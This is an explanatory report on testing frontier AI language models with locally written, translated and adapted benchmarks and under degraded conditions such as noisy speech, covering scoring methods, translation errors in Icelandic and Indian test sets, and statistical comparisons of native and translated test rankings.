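# Testing frontier AI models on local benchmarks and under degraded real-world conditions

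## What a benchmark score measures and what local or degraded testing changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The models in this report are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and businesses and governments consider those scores when choosing one.

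Standard benchmarks are fixed, widely used tests. Most of the best-known ones began in English, including MMLU, a large 2021 set of multiple-choice exam questions. Testers tend to run them under clean conditions, with typed text, a steady connection and tools that respond. Many people use the models in quite different conditions. A farmer in the Indian state of Bihar, for example, may ask about a sick crop aloud in Hindi, on a cheap phone, with a pump running nearby.

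Two kinds of tests are meant to measure how well a model serves someone like that. A local benchmark takes its questions, tasks or scoring standards from one country, region or community. A test under degraded conditions runs the model with worse input, tools, networks or devices and compares the result with a clean run, called the reference condition.

### How a question becomes a score

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams, and follows the usual scoring steps. The evaluator takes one question (an item), adds the four answer options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and sends the whole text to the model as a prompt. A short program records 1 if the letter in the model's reply matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the accuracy. *INCLUDE-2.0*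 averages within each language first and then across languages, so a language with few questions counts as much as one with many.

Every step of a test affects the score. A model that picks the right option but ignores the requested format gets a zero, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their letter rule mixes knowledge with the ability to follow instructions. The model's provider and settings can also affect the score. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to record the provider and settings such as how much the model reasons before answering.

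Free-form answers are harder to score than multiple-choice letters. The simplest rule, exact match, accepts only the wording in the key. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, gives an example in which the key has "March twenty-three" and the model answered "March 23". Exact match rejects this answer, but an annotator, a person who labels questions or scores answers, would accept it. Annotators are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Google's Gemini gave the "March 23" answer 5 out of 5, while Google's smaller Gemma-3-12B gave it 1, so a model's score depends partly on which judge is used.

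Some tests give the model a task instead of a question. A model that carries out a task over several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, is called an agent. Its score may depend on what it did, such as whether the right appointment is in the calendar, and the tools become part of the test conditions.

### What the average estimates

The questions in a benchmark matter mainly for what the answers indicate. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The claim is whatever the benchmark's users conclude from the score, and validity is the degree to which the score supports that conclusion.

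A benchmark can lack validity even when all its questions are sound and its answer key is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high AIME score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. The questions sample a narrower range of problems than a claim about general mathematical ability covers.

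*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) models benchmark questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A single accuracy figure can stand for either, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

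A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty as a range around the score, built by a method that would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. For generalized accuracy, the basic method divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items to get the standard error, then extends the interval about two standard errors on each side of the score. A model that answers 80% of 500 independent questions correctly has an interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, is an exception among local tests. It reports 95% intervals and identifies the models that it cannot distinguish from the leader.

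The interval covers only the chance variation from sampling similar questions under the same conditions. It does not cover the changes in language or conditions that local and degraded testing introduce. Ten thousand more English exam questions would narrow the interval around the English exam score but would not reduce the uncertainty about the score on spoken Telugu.

### Changing the content and changing the conditions

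A test can differ from the standard benchmark in its content or its conditions. Changing the content means using a different group's questions, laws and norms, so a correct answer requires different knowledge. When only the conditions change, the correct answer stays the same but is harder to reach because the input is noisy, a tool fails or the network drops. The table shows an invented question about yellowing wheat under the four combinations of content and conditions.

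| | Reference condition: clean typed text | Degraded condition: speech on a cheap phone, with noise and a poor line |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard content** | A user types in English: "Which nutrient does wheat probably lack if its older leaves turn yellow first?" The answer is in textbooks everywhere. | The user speaks the same English question beside a tractor. The answer is still in the textbooks, but the system has to recover the words first. |
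| **Local content** | A farmer in Bihar types in Hindi, asking which locally sold fertilizer to put on yellowing wheat and how much per *kattha*. The answer depends on local products and on the size of a local land unit. | The farmer speaks the Hindi question in the field. The system needs the local knowledge and also has to recover the words, among them the local terms. |

Many real users are in the bottom right cell, and the errors there can be strange. Digital Green, a non-profit, runs FarmerChat, an advice service for small farmers. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports 194 cases in FarmerChat recordings in which speech recognition turned *khad* (fertilizer) into *khadya* (food), and 153 in which *bij* (seed) became *bich* (in-between). An earlier Digital Green study, *Benchmarking Automatic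 Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026), lists *gehun* (wheat) heard as *gaon* (village).

A model's score with both noise and local content has to be tested directly, because it can't be calculated from the scores in the other three conditions. Suppose a model scores 90 with neither, 80 with noise alone and 75 with local content alone. If the two losses added up, the score with both would be 65. It could be lower, because noise may obscure the crop and chemical names needed to answer a local question. It could also be a little higher, because noise can't further reduce the score on questions the model already gets wrong for lack of local knowledge.

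The table's bottom row includes both language and required knowledge because local tests usually change them together, but a translation can change the language and keep the knowledge the same. Even then, the translation may alter the question's meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, was given a VākQA question in Telugu about "our country's first satellite" and correctly answered Aryabhata, the Indian satellite. Given the English translation, it answered Sputnik. The translation lost the Telugu wording's clear indication that "our country" was India.

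VākQA is useful because it asks the same questions in different forms. Akkiraju and colleagues gave Gemini 2,001 questions in typed Telugu, typed English and spoken Telugu, and had a Gemini judge score the answers from 1 to 5. Typed Telugu averaged 3.63, typed English 3.52 and spoken Telugu 3.28. The drop from typed to spoken Telugu was 0.35 points, about three times the drop from typed Telugu to typed English. Speech lowered the score on 21% of the questions and raised it on 13%. The study did not test spoken English, so the results cannot show whether noise and language make each other worse.

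### Why a standard score may not carry over

The most obvious reason is that a local question may need knowledge that the standard test doesn't cover. *Marking benchmarks* (2026), an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, gives the example of fraud. Scams in India often exploit UPI (the national instant-payment system), one-time passcodes or Aadhaar identity numbers, and a model that does well on American fraud questions may not recognise these patterns. Romanou and colleagues found that the four commercial models they tested averaged 14.5 percentage points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region. Both kinds of question were about particular places, so a good score on well-known local facts is weak evidence of how a model will do on obscure ones.

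A model may also know the subject but handle the language badly. Questions in mathematics or physics, whose answers are the same everywhere, help to expose this. On such questions, Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, scored 53.8% in English translation and 37.5% in the original languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher in the original languages, with 81.1% against 75.5% in English. Part of that reversal may come from the translations, which Romanou and colleagues produced by machine without a full human check. Still, we can't assume that every model is strongest in English. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), which tests knowledge of Indian agriculture, law, finance and traditional medicine, found models generally better in English than in Hindi, but it is a year older.

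Many deployed services use translation instead of relying on the model's own skill in the user's language. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a group of farm advice services, most of which run an English model behind separate translation software. A standard English score then covers the model but not the translation before and after it. In VākQA, Gemini averaged 3.63 on typed Telugu questions and 3.52 on human translations of them into English, but only 3.05 and 2.74 on English translations from two machine translation systems.

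Surroundings can interfere even when a model's knowledge and language are adequate. Singh and colleagues found that one commercial speech recogniser lost the point of the farmer's question in 6% of low-noise clips and 10% of high-noise clips. The service passed on the faulty transcripts without warning, so the farmer would get a fluent answer to the wrong question. The four-point difference is only a rough measure of the effect of noise, because a language model judged whether the meaning had survived and the noisy clips were different recordings from the quiet ones. In Digital Green's earlier collection, high noise was about four times as common in Odia, a language of eastern India, as in Hindi, so some of the apparent effect of noise may be due to language. Without the low-noise clips for comparison, a tester might attribute the full 10% to noise.

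*Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes lung-disease screening in India where the model's measures held steady in controlled tests, but its predictions in the field were more sensitive to microphones, operators and infrastructure. The paper gives no figures for the difference but concludes that evaluators should test the deployed system as a whole.

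A lower score might matter little if every model lost the same amount, because a buyer could still choose the best one from the standard ranking. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translated MMLU and on tests written locally in Nordic and Baltic countries. It used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests order the same way minus the share they order differently. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. For Swedish entrance and licensing exams, tau was 0.89, so the tests agreed on roughly 95% of pairs. For facts about Sweden, it was 0.51, or agreement on about 75% of pairs. The Swedish facts test was also the only one with free-form answers, so the format may account for some of the disagreement.

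Most buyers look at the top of the ranking, which is less stable than the ranking as a whole. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average in INCLUDE-2.0, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages, and the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of them. A buyer working in one of those 8 languages has good reason to ignore the overall winner. For the other 28, we can't tell from the data which model is better.

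### Who runs these tests

AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models, do much of the government work. Several belong to the network behind the NAAIMES guidance, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. University groups build many of the local benchmarks. INCLUDE-2.0 came largely from Swiss, British and German universities, and AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is preparing a suite for Indian users. Non-profits such as Digital Green and Wadhwani AI, where Pant and colleagues work, contribute evidence from services already in use. Companies test their own models. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reported that a group of them made commitments in New Delhi in February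 2026 that include multilingual and contextual evaluations.

Shared rules for this work are at an early stage. The network completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers automated tests of models and leaves agents and adversarial safety testing to other guidance.

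## Translated, adapted and locally written questions

A team that wants to test models for Iceland or India can get questions in three ways. It can translate an existing benchmark, usually an English one. It can adapt that benchmark by translating it and replacing names, places and customs that make little sense locally. Or it can build a native benchmark by writing new questions in the local language or collecting existing ones from sources such as old exam papers.

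Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented non-English test sets. About 61% of the sets consisted of original text, 13% were translated by people and roughly a fifth by machine. Although original text is common in research, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, point out that developers more often evaluate language models on translations from English.

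### What each method costs and keeps

Translation is the cheapest method because software can do most of the work. It also keeps every item matched across languages, so a tester can ask a model the same question in English and in Tamil and compare the answers. But the wording may suffer, and the subject matter still comes from the source country.

Adaptation needs someone who knows both cultures to check every item. The developers of SloPragEval, a Slovenian test of implied meaning, changed the cultural references in an English original and completely rewrote some examples (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025, *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*). Rewritten items no longer match their source, which makes the two versions less comparable. Lighter changes can also affect scores. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat,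 2026) cites work in which researchers set GSM8K word problems in other regions without changing the mathematics and got consistently different scores.

A native benchmark usually takes the most labour to build. For an Estonian exam test, Lillepalu and Alumäe (*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, 2025) converted PDFs of state exams held between 2003 and 2024 to text, corrected the conversion errors and rearranged the material by hand into 1,614 multiple-choice questions. For a trivia test, they scanned 400 cards from an Estonian board game. Because such questions have no counterparts in other languages, a score of 70 in Estonian and 60 in Lithuanian may only mean that the Lithuanian questions were harder.

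For INCLUDE, the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, a team led by the Swiss university EPFL collected more than 197,000 questions from local academic, professional and licensing exams in 44 languages, according to EPFL's *Beyond translation*. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, answered about 77% correctly. Models consistently did worse on regional history than on world history, even within the same language.

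A "native" question comes from a local source, but it isn't always about a local subject. An Estonian chemistry exam is native, but most of its questions could have been written anywhere. Thellmann and colleagues labelled the items in two parts of INCLUDE and found that about 17% of the Estonian questions and 69% of the Lithuanian ones were culture-specific, meaning that answering them requires knowledge of a particular place or culture.

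### How translation changes a question

A fluent translation can still change the task. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had leading language models translate two English benchmarks with a general-purpose prompt, then looked for items whose task had changed. One of the benchmarks was MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. In programming, the letters of a *substring* must be next to each other in the original text, while the letters of a *subsequence* can have gaps between them. If the translator uses one everyday word for both, a model being tested can write a correct program for the wrong task and get no credit.

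The other benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of American school science questions. Some ask for the option that is *not* true, and a translator who weakens the "except" reverses the correct answer. In other items, options such as "increase" and "decrease" became nearly identical in translation. A genetics question offers R, rr, Rr and RR as answers, and the last three become identical in a script without capital letters. The translating models also corrected mistakes in the English originals without flagging the changes, which may improve the items but prevents a fair comparison with the English score.

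*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in Icelandic benchmarks. In a version of ARC-Challenge, Louis Pasteur had become Louis Guðmundsson, apparently because the translating model tried to adapt the names. The change removed the only clue to who the man was. In one question from Belebele, a reading test, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option was the word for the bird. One published science item consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

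To find out how common such errors are, three of the paper's authors rated samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed. In the machine translation of HellaSwag, a commonsense test, they rated none of the 250 sampled items valid. In machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% were valid, though that sample had only 28 items. By contrast, they found no severe flaws among 109 items from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted. The raters knew which benchmarks were machine translations, and this may have made them stricter. They also disagreed fairly often about how serious a flaw was.

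Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two of the ARC-Challenge translations in the audit. Raters found 55% of the items valid and 7% severely flawed in one, compared with 20% valid and 37% severely flawed in the other. The choice of translation model can't explain that difference, so the instructions and checks used with it probably matter a good deal.

Automatic checks catch some of the errors. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat built a process in which a model translates each item, a model judge scores the translation and marks its errors, and a model repairs anything that scores below 98%. Native speakers then reviewed the items that still failed and a random fifth of the accepted ones. They found 26.9% of the accepted translations invalid. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali translations valid but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones. The team put the reviewers' corrections into the released benchmark, but nobody reviewed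 the other four fifths of the accepted items, and about a quarter of those probably have similar faults.

### Whose knowledge MMLU tests

Even a perfect translation keeps the original subject matter. One ARC-Challenge question is about why Nevada gets so little rain, which Icelandic pupils have no particular reason to know.

Global-MMLU, a 2025 project by Shivalika Singh, Angelika Romanou and colleagues, measured how much of MMLU depends on cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Annotators labelled 2,850 of its questions by the knowledge they require. A question counted as "culturally sensitive" unless more than half of its annotators said it needed no such knowledge. Vintar and colleagues report that 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive under that rule. Of the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

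The Global-MMLU team also found that model rankings shift when only the culturally sensitive questions count. Thellmann and colleagues later checked this by ranking 29 models on equal numbers of culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic MMLU questions, in English and in five translations. The rankings changed little, with Kendall's tau, which measures ranking agreement, between 0.91 and 0.94.

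The two findings are compatible. Twenty-nine models form 406 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that about 18 of those pairs change order. If some of them are near the top of the ranking, the change will look important to anyone choosing a model.

The agreement is also high because the culturally sensitive part of MMLU is mostly about the West, and much of it is about the United States. A question about American law is still about American law after it is translated into Danish. A ranking on those questions is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do on questions about Denmark.

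### Local questions change scores more than rankings

Hupkes and Bogoychev built MultiLoKo to compare local questions with translated ones. For each of 31 languages, they sampled passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from a singer unknown outside Sweden to YouTube, and the team dropped topics that were too global. Native speakers then wrote difficult questions with one short answer. A separate group reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one. The team dropped a question if either of them thought the given answer was wrong or read the question differently.

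This left 500 questions per language. Human translators and Google Translate then each translated the English questions into the 30 other languages and the other languages' questions into English. So a tester can score a model in Swedish both on questions about Swedish topics and on translated questions about topics familiar to English speakers.

GPT-4o's two scores differed by as much as 22 points in one language, and by 14 points in the opposite direction in another. Each published score is based on 250 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 8 points. The largest differences are well above that, but many of the smaller ones may be noise.

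The gaps also reflect both the models' ability and the difficulty of the questions. Models scored second highest in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, but Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers set easier questions.

Switching from local to translated questions did not change the ranking of the 11 models. One reason is that the ranking used averages over all the languages, where gains in some cancel losses in others. Another is that the models' average scores were far apart, ranging from 2.5% to 34.4%. The models also date from around 2024. The result supports using translated questions to compare models on a multilingual average, but it is of little help to a team that wants to know which model is best in Swedish.

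Machine and human translation also gave almost the same ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.97. The only changes were three swaps between neighbouring models whose scores did not differ significantly. However, every model scored lower on average on the machine translations, by between 2% and 34% of its score on the human ones, and in single languages the loss could exceed 20 points. A developer who used machine translation to decide which language needs work could easily pick the wrong one.

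### Which tests agree with people's preferences

Two benchmarks can agree without either reflecting what users want, so Wu and colleagues compared how 30 models ranked on several benchmarks with how they ranked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

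Scores on CMMLU, a test built from Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68 with Chinese users' votes, compared with 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for Global-MMLU's human translation. Wu and colleagues conclude that translation is not enough and that localized benchmarks are crucial.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which comes from one native test in one language. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. In the same comparison, translated ARC reached 0.82 in Chinese and a translated version of GSM8K reached 0.86, both higher than the Chinese-written exam's correlation. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and suffers less from translation. The subject of a test may therefore matter more than where its questions came from. The voters' interests may also matter, since people in the chat logs that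 the team examined mostly wanted help with writing, general reasoning and programming, which don't need much knowledge of Chinese institutions.

Results from other languages point the same way, but less strongly. Lillepalu and Alumäe asked people to compare 12 models' answers to 57 open-ended questions in Estonian. Scores on the native exam test correlated 0.86 with the human ratings. However, the study had no translated exam for comparison, and 47 of the 57 questions were translated from an English set. Lillepalu and Alumäe also cite Korean results in which a native test correlated 0.94 with a human ranking of the models, while translated MMLU correlated 0.86, which is still high.

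Thellmann and colleagues raise a more general objection to such comparisons. Strong models do well on nearly everything, so almost any two rankings will agree to some extent. A high correlation may mean only that both tests separate large models from small ones. The objection applies equally to claims in favour of translation, including the unchanged ranking in MultiLoKo.

### What a translated score adds

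Thellmann and colleagues addressed the objection by asking whether a model's translated MMLU score helps predict its native score once its size and command of the language are known. If it doesn't, the buyer learns nothing new from the translated test.

They formed seven pairs, each consisting of a native test and a DeepL translation of MMLU in the same language. The languages were Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The 29 models were all ones that anyone can download, from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size). For each pair, the team fitted two equations across the models:

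- native score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × reading score
- native score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × reading score + *d* × translated MMLU score

The reading score is the model's Belebele score in the same language, used as a proxy for its command of that language. Each equation's R² is the share of the variation in native scores that it accounts for. The increase in R² from the first equation to the second is the additional share accounted for by including translated MMLU.

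Adding any variable raises R² a little, so the team used three checks. A significance test compared the improvement with what chance would give. The team also redrew the set of 29 models at random 5,000 times and refitted the equations to see whether *d* stayed above zero. Finally, it left out each of the 17 model families in turn, in case one family, such as Llama, was responsible for the result. The team called an effect robust if it passed all three checks, and marginal if it passed the significance test but failed one or both of the others.

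| Native test | Culture-specific items | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Models shared in top 5 / top 3 | R² without → with translated MMLU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 | 5 / 1 | 85.6% → 98.4% | Robust |
| Estonian state exams | 45% | 0.88 | 5 / 2 | 95.4% → 97.9% | Robust |
| Lithuanian part of INCLUDE | 69% | 0.87 | 5 / 1 | 89.0% → 96.5% | Robust |
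| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 86% | 0.85 | 4 / 1 | 93.4% → 97.5% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 3 / 1 | 95.1% → 96.0% | Marginal |
| Estonian part of INCLUDE | 17% | 0.72 | 3 / 2 | 81.8% → 87.7% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 98% | 0.51 | 3 / 1 | 35.3% → 38.8% | No effect found |

The Swedish exams give the clearest case for translation. Model size and reading skill left about 14% of the differences unexplained, and translated MMLU accounted for nearly all of that. Most of these exam questions are about medicine, mathematics or physics, which MMLU also covers. In the Danish tests, size and reading skill explained 95% of the differences. The translated score added less than one percentage point, and its effect was no longer significant when the team left out any one of three model families. Most of the agreement measured by the tau of 0.82 would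 therefore have been there without MMLU.

The table doesn't quite show that translation works for general questions and fails for culture-specific ones. The Norwegian quiz is 86% culture-specific and has a robust effect, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE is 17% culture-specific and has a marginal one. The Estonian set has only 224 questions, which may explain its unstable result. The percentages are also approximate, because a language model assigned the labels. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 91% of a 500-item sample, and it was more likely to call a general question culture-specific than the reverse. Thellmann and colleagues think the effect depends on how much the native test overlaps with MMLU in content. That is plausible, but seven pairs are limited evidence for it.

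Translated MMLU might also improve the prediction only because some models know MMLU's content well in any language. The team tested this by adding each model's English MMLU score to both equations. The translated score still improved the prediction in six of the seven pairs, so it contains information that the English score lacks.

Translation clearly failed only for the Swedish facts test, partly perhaps because of the free-form answers mentioned earlier. The Danish tests are almost as culture-specific and still reached a tau of 0.82 in multiple-choice form, which suggests that local content alone does not explain the failure. MultiLoKo also supports this, since its local and translated questions both need free-form answers and the ranking did not change between them. However, that ranking covered many languages at once, and Danish civics may be easier to find in training data than minor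 Swedish celebrities. A multiple-choice version of the Swedish facts test would help show whether the answer format contributed to the failure.

The models also vary so widely in size that many pairs of models were easy to rank. The leading commercial models, which the study did not include, are much closer in ability. The top of the rankings hints at how well native and translated tests would agree on such models. In four of the seven pairs of tests, the native and translated versions agreed on at least four of the top five models, but in five of the seven they agreed on only one of the top three.

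### Errors in native benchmarks

Locally written questions have errors too. In an Icelandic question-and-answer set, Ingimundarson and colleagues found a question about the capital of Bolivia paired with a text about Kim Jong-un. Another question asks when people in Iceland first boiled tap water, and the answer given is that water boils at 100°C. Researchers had built the set to train systems that search for answers, and others later turned it into a benchmark.

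The same happened with transcripts of the Icelandic parliament, which supply most of the sentences for a grammar test called ScaLA. Some sentences are interrupted by the note "Speaker rings", which records the presiding officer ringing a bell, but the answer key marks them as correct Icelandic. ScaLA's developers had checked their method only on a sample of Danish.

Using local source text does not ensure that a language model will write valid questions. In one set generated from Icelandic Wikipedia, fewer than half the sampled items were valid. A similar set that people had checked and corrected was much better.

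NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also found faulty questions in MILU, a large test built from Indian exams. They removed 2,234 questions because part of the text was missing and 480 because they referred to a figure or passage that wasn't there. They also audited IndicIFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions in Indian languages, and found faults in the scoring programs. One program that counts letters replaced any non-Latin character with a random Latin one, so its score didn't measure whether the model had followed the instruction. The part of IndicIFEval originally written in Indian languages had more faulty items than the translated part.

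The effect of such errors on conclusions is less clear. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether they change rankings. After the MILU clean-up, the three models that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat retested gained between 1.4 and 1.6 points. Errors spread that evenly would lower every model's score slightly without changing which model scores best, but three models are too few to rely on.

### When a translated test is good enough

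A translated test is good enough for making a shortlist if the original covers the subject well and native speakers have checked the items. A Swedish hospital could use translated MMLU to narrow 29 models to five and expect much the same five from the Swedish licensing exams. It should not use the translated test to choose the best model, since only one model ranked in the top three on both tests.

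The translated score is also a poor guide to how well a model will do in a given language. MultiLoKo's gaps of 20 points or more are large enough to make an acceptable service unacceptable. A team that needs to know how well a model performs in a language, or to choose between models that perform similarly, needs native questions, and probably more than the 224 in the Estonian part of INCLUDE.

Better translation won't make a benchmark test local law, institutions or little-known facts that the original leaves out. MMLU contains no questions about Danish residence rules, and translating it into Danish does not add any. Translated safety prompts have the same limit because they reflect the source country's idea of what is harmful. A model may do badly on a native test because it lacks the local knowledge or because it misunderstands the language, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

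## Separating language skill from local knowledge

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a Telugu question about a local festival. To fix the error, a developer has to know whether the model lacks the fact or misread the Telugu. Missing knowledge calls for more text about the region, while poor reading calls for more training in the language.

The obvious check is to ask the question again in English. A right answer suggests that the model knows the fact and had trouble with the Telugu. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because models can't always use in one language what they learned in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained a model on data with no Persian text about certain subjects, so whatever the model knew about them in Persian had to come from English. The paper reported a transfer score of 39.9% and concluded that most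 of the English knowledge did not carry over. A fact learned from Telugu text could be just as hard to recall in English.

When a question is switched to English, the model probably reads it better but may recall the local fact less well. The change in score shows only the net result of these two effects.

### Two kinds of question in two languages

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure the two effects separately by adding questions that need no local knowledge. If a model does worse on those in Telugu than in English, poor reading is the likely reason, and the researchers can subtract that loss from the result on local questions. They gathered 79 models and 13 languages and used four conditions:

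| | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Culture-agnostic questions** | Translation from Global-MMLU | English original |
| **Culture-specific questions** | Local original | Translation by Claude Sonnet 4 |

Each language had the same 2,058 culture-agnostic questions. The culture-specific questions came from INCLUDE and five national or regional tests, ranging from 73 in Japanese to 1,000 in Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Native speakers reviewed the English translations and checked whether each question needed local knowledge, and the team dropped questions that failed either check. It also dropped models that scored 35% or less in any condition, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

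### The item response model

The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, which makes percentages awkward to compare. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test taker. Its simplest version has one parameter per question:

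P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at two units above it is 88%. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 units and a rise from 85% to 95% is 1.21 units.

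The method estimates a separate ability for each model in each of the four conditions. It assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so subtracting a model's English ability from its local-language ability on the same questions cancels out the difficulty. Within each set, the estimated abilities have an average correlation of 0.996 with plain accuracy, so the method mainly converts percentages into log-odds.

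Three gaps follow:

- **Global gap** = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions
- **Local gap** = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions
- **Knowledge gap** = local gap − global gap

Economists call this kind of calculation a difference-in-differences. The global gap estimates how much the model loses by reading the local language. If the model loses the same amount on local questions, the remainder after subtraction comes from better access to local knowledge through the local language.

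For Telugu and Nepali, the average global gap was −1.22 log-odds and the average local gap was −0.27, so the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a local question correctly in English, a loss of 1.22 would lower that chance to 41% in Telugu. The actual loss of 0.27 lowers it only to 64%. The knowledge gap is the difference between 41% and 64%, expressed in log-odds.

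### An advantage hidden by poor reading

The selection of models in the main results all did better in English than in every local language on culture-agnostic questions, by an average of 0.79. On culture-specific questions, the local language was ahead by 0.48 for Chinese and 0.42 for French, but behind for most others. After the subtraction, the local language was ahead in 98% of model-language combinations.

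| Languages, from fewest to most digital resources | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Models read better-resourced languages better, but the knowledge gap shows no such trend and depends more on where a model comes from. Six Chinese models had an average knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the other models.

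The four commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had some of the smallest reading losses. In most languages, they did better on local questions in the local language even before the subtraction. In weaker models, poor reading hides the same advantage, which is the "masked advantage" of the title.

All five models that developers had trained further on a single language did better on local questions in that language than in English. Compared with general models, their knowledge gaps were larger in Greek and Polish but 0.16 smaller in Persian and Arabic. Extra training seems to improve reading more reliably than it improves access to local knowledge.

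Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak local-language scores often come from limited skill in the language rather than missing knowledge. The knowledge gap can't establish this, because it compares how well a model recalls facts in two languages, not how many facts it knows. A model that knew very few facts about Nepal could still have a large positive gap if it recalled them better in Nepali.

### Translation could favour the result

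The two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The culture-agnostic questions were first written in English, so any translation errors lower the local-language score and make the global gap more negative. The culture-specific questions were first written in the local language, so translation errors lower the English score and make the local gap more positive. Both effects increase the knowledge gap.

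For this study, native speakers checked only the culture-specific translations. The other translations came from Global-MMLU, and their quality varies by language. *Global MMLU* (2024) started with Google Translate. Professionals then edited the Arabic, French and Hindi versions, and OpenAI supplied professional translations for Bengali, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Volunteers corrected part of the Persian and Telugu versions. The paper lists no human edits for Nepali, Dutch, Greek or Polish, so those questions are presumably still Google's output. Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the largest knowledge gap, therefore have some of the least reliable translations.

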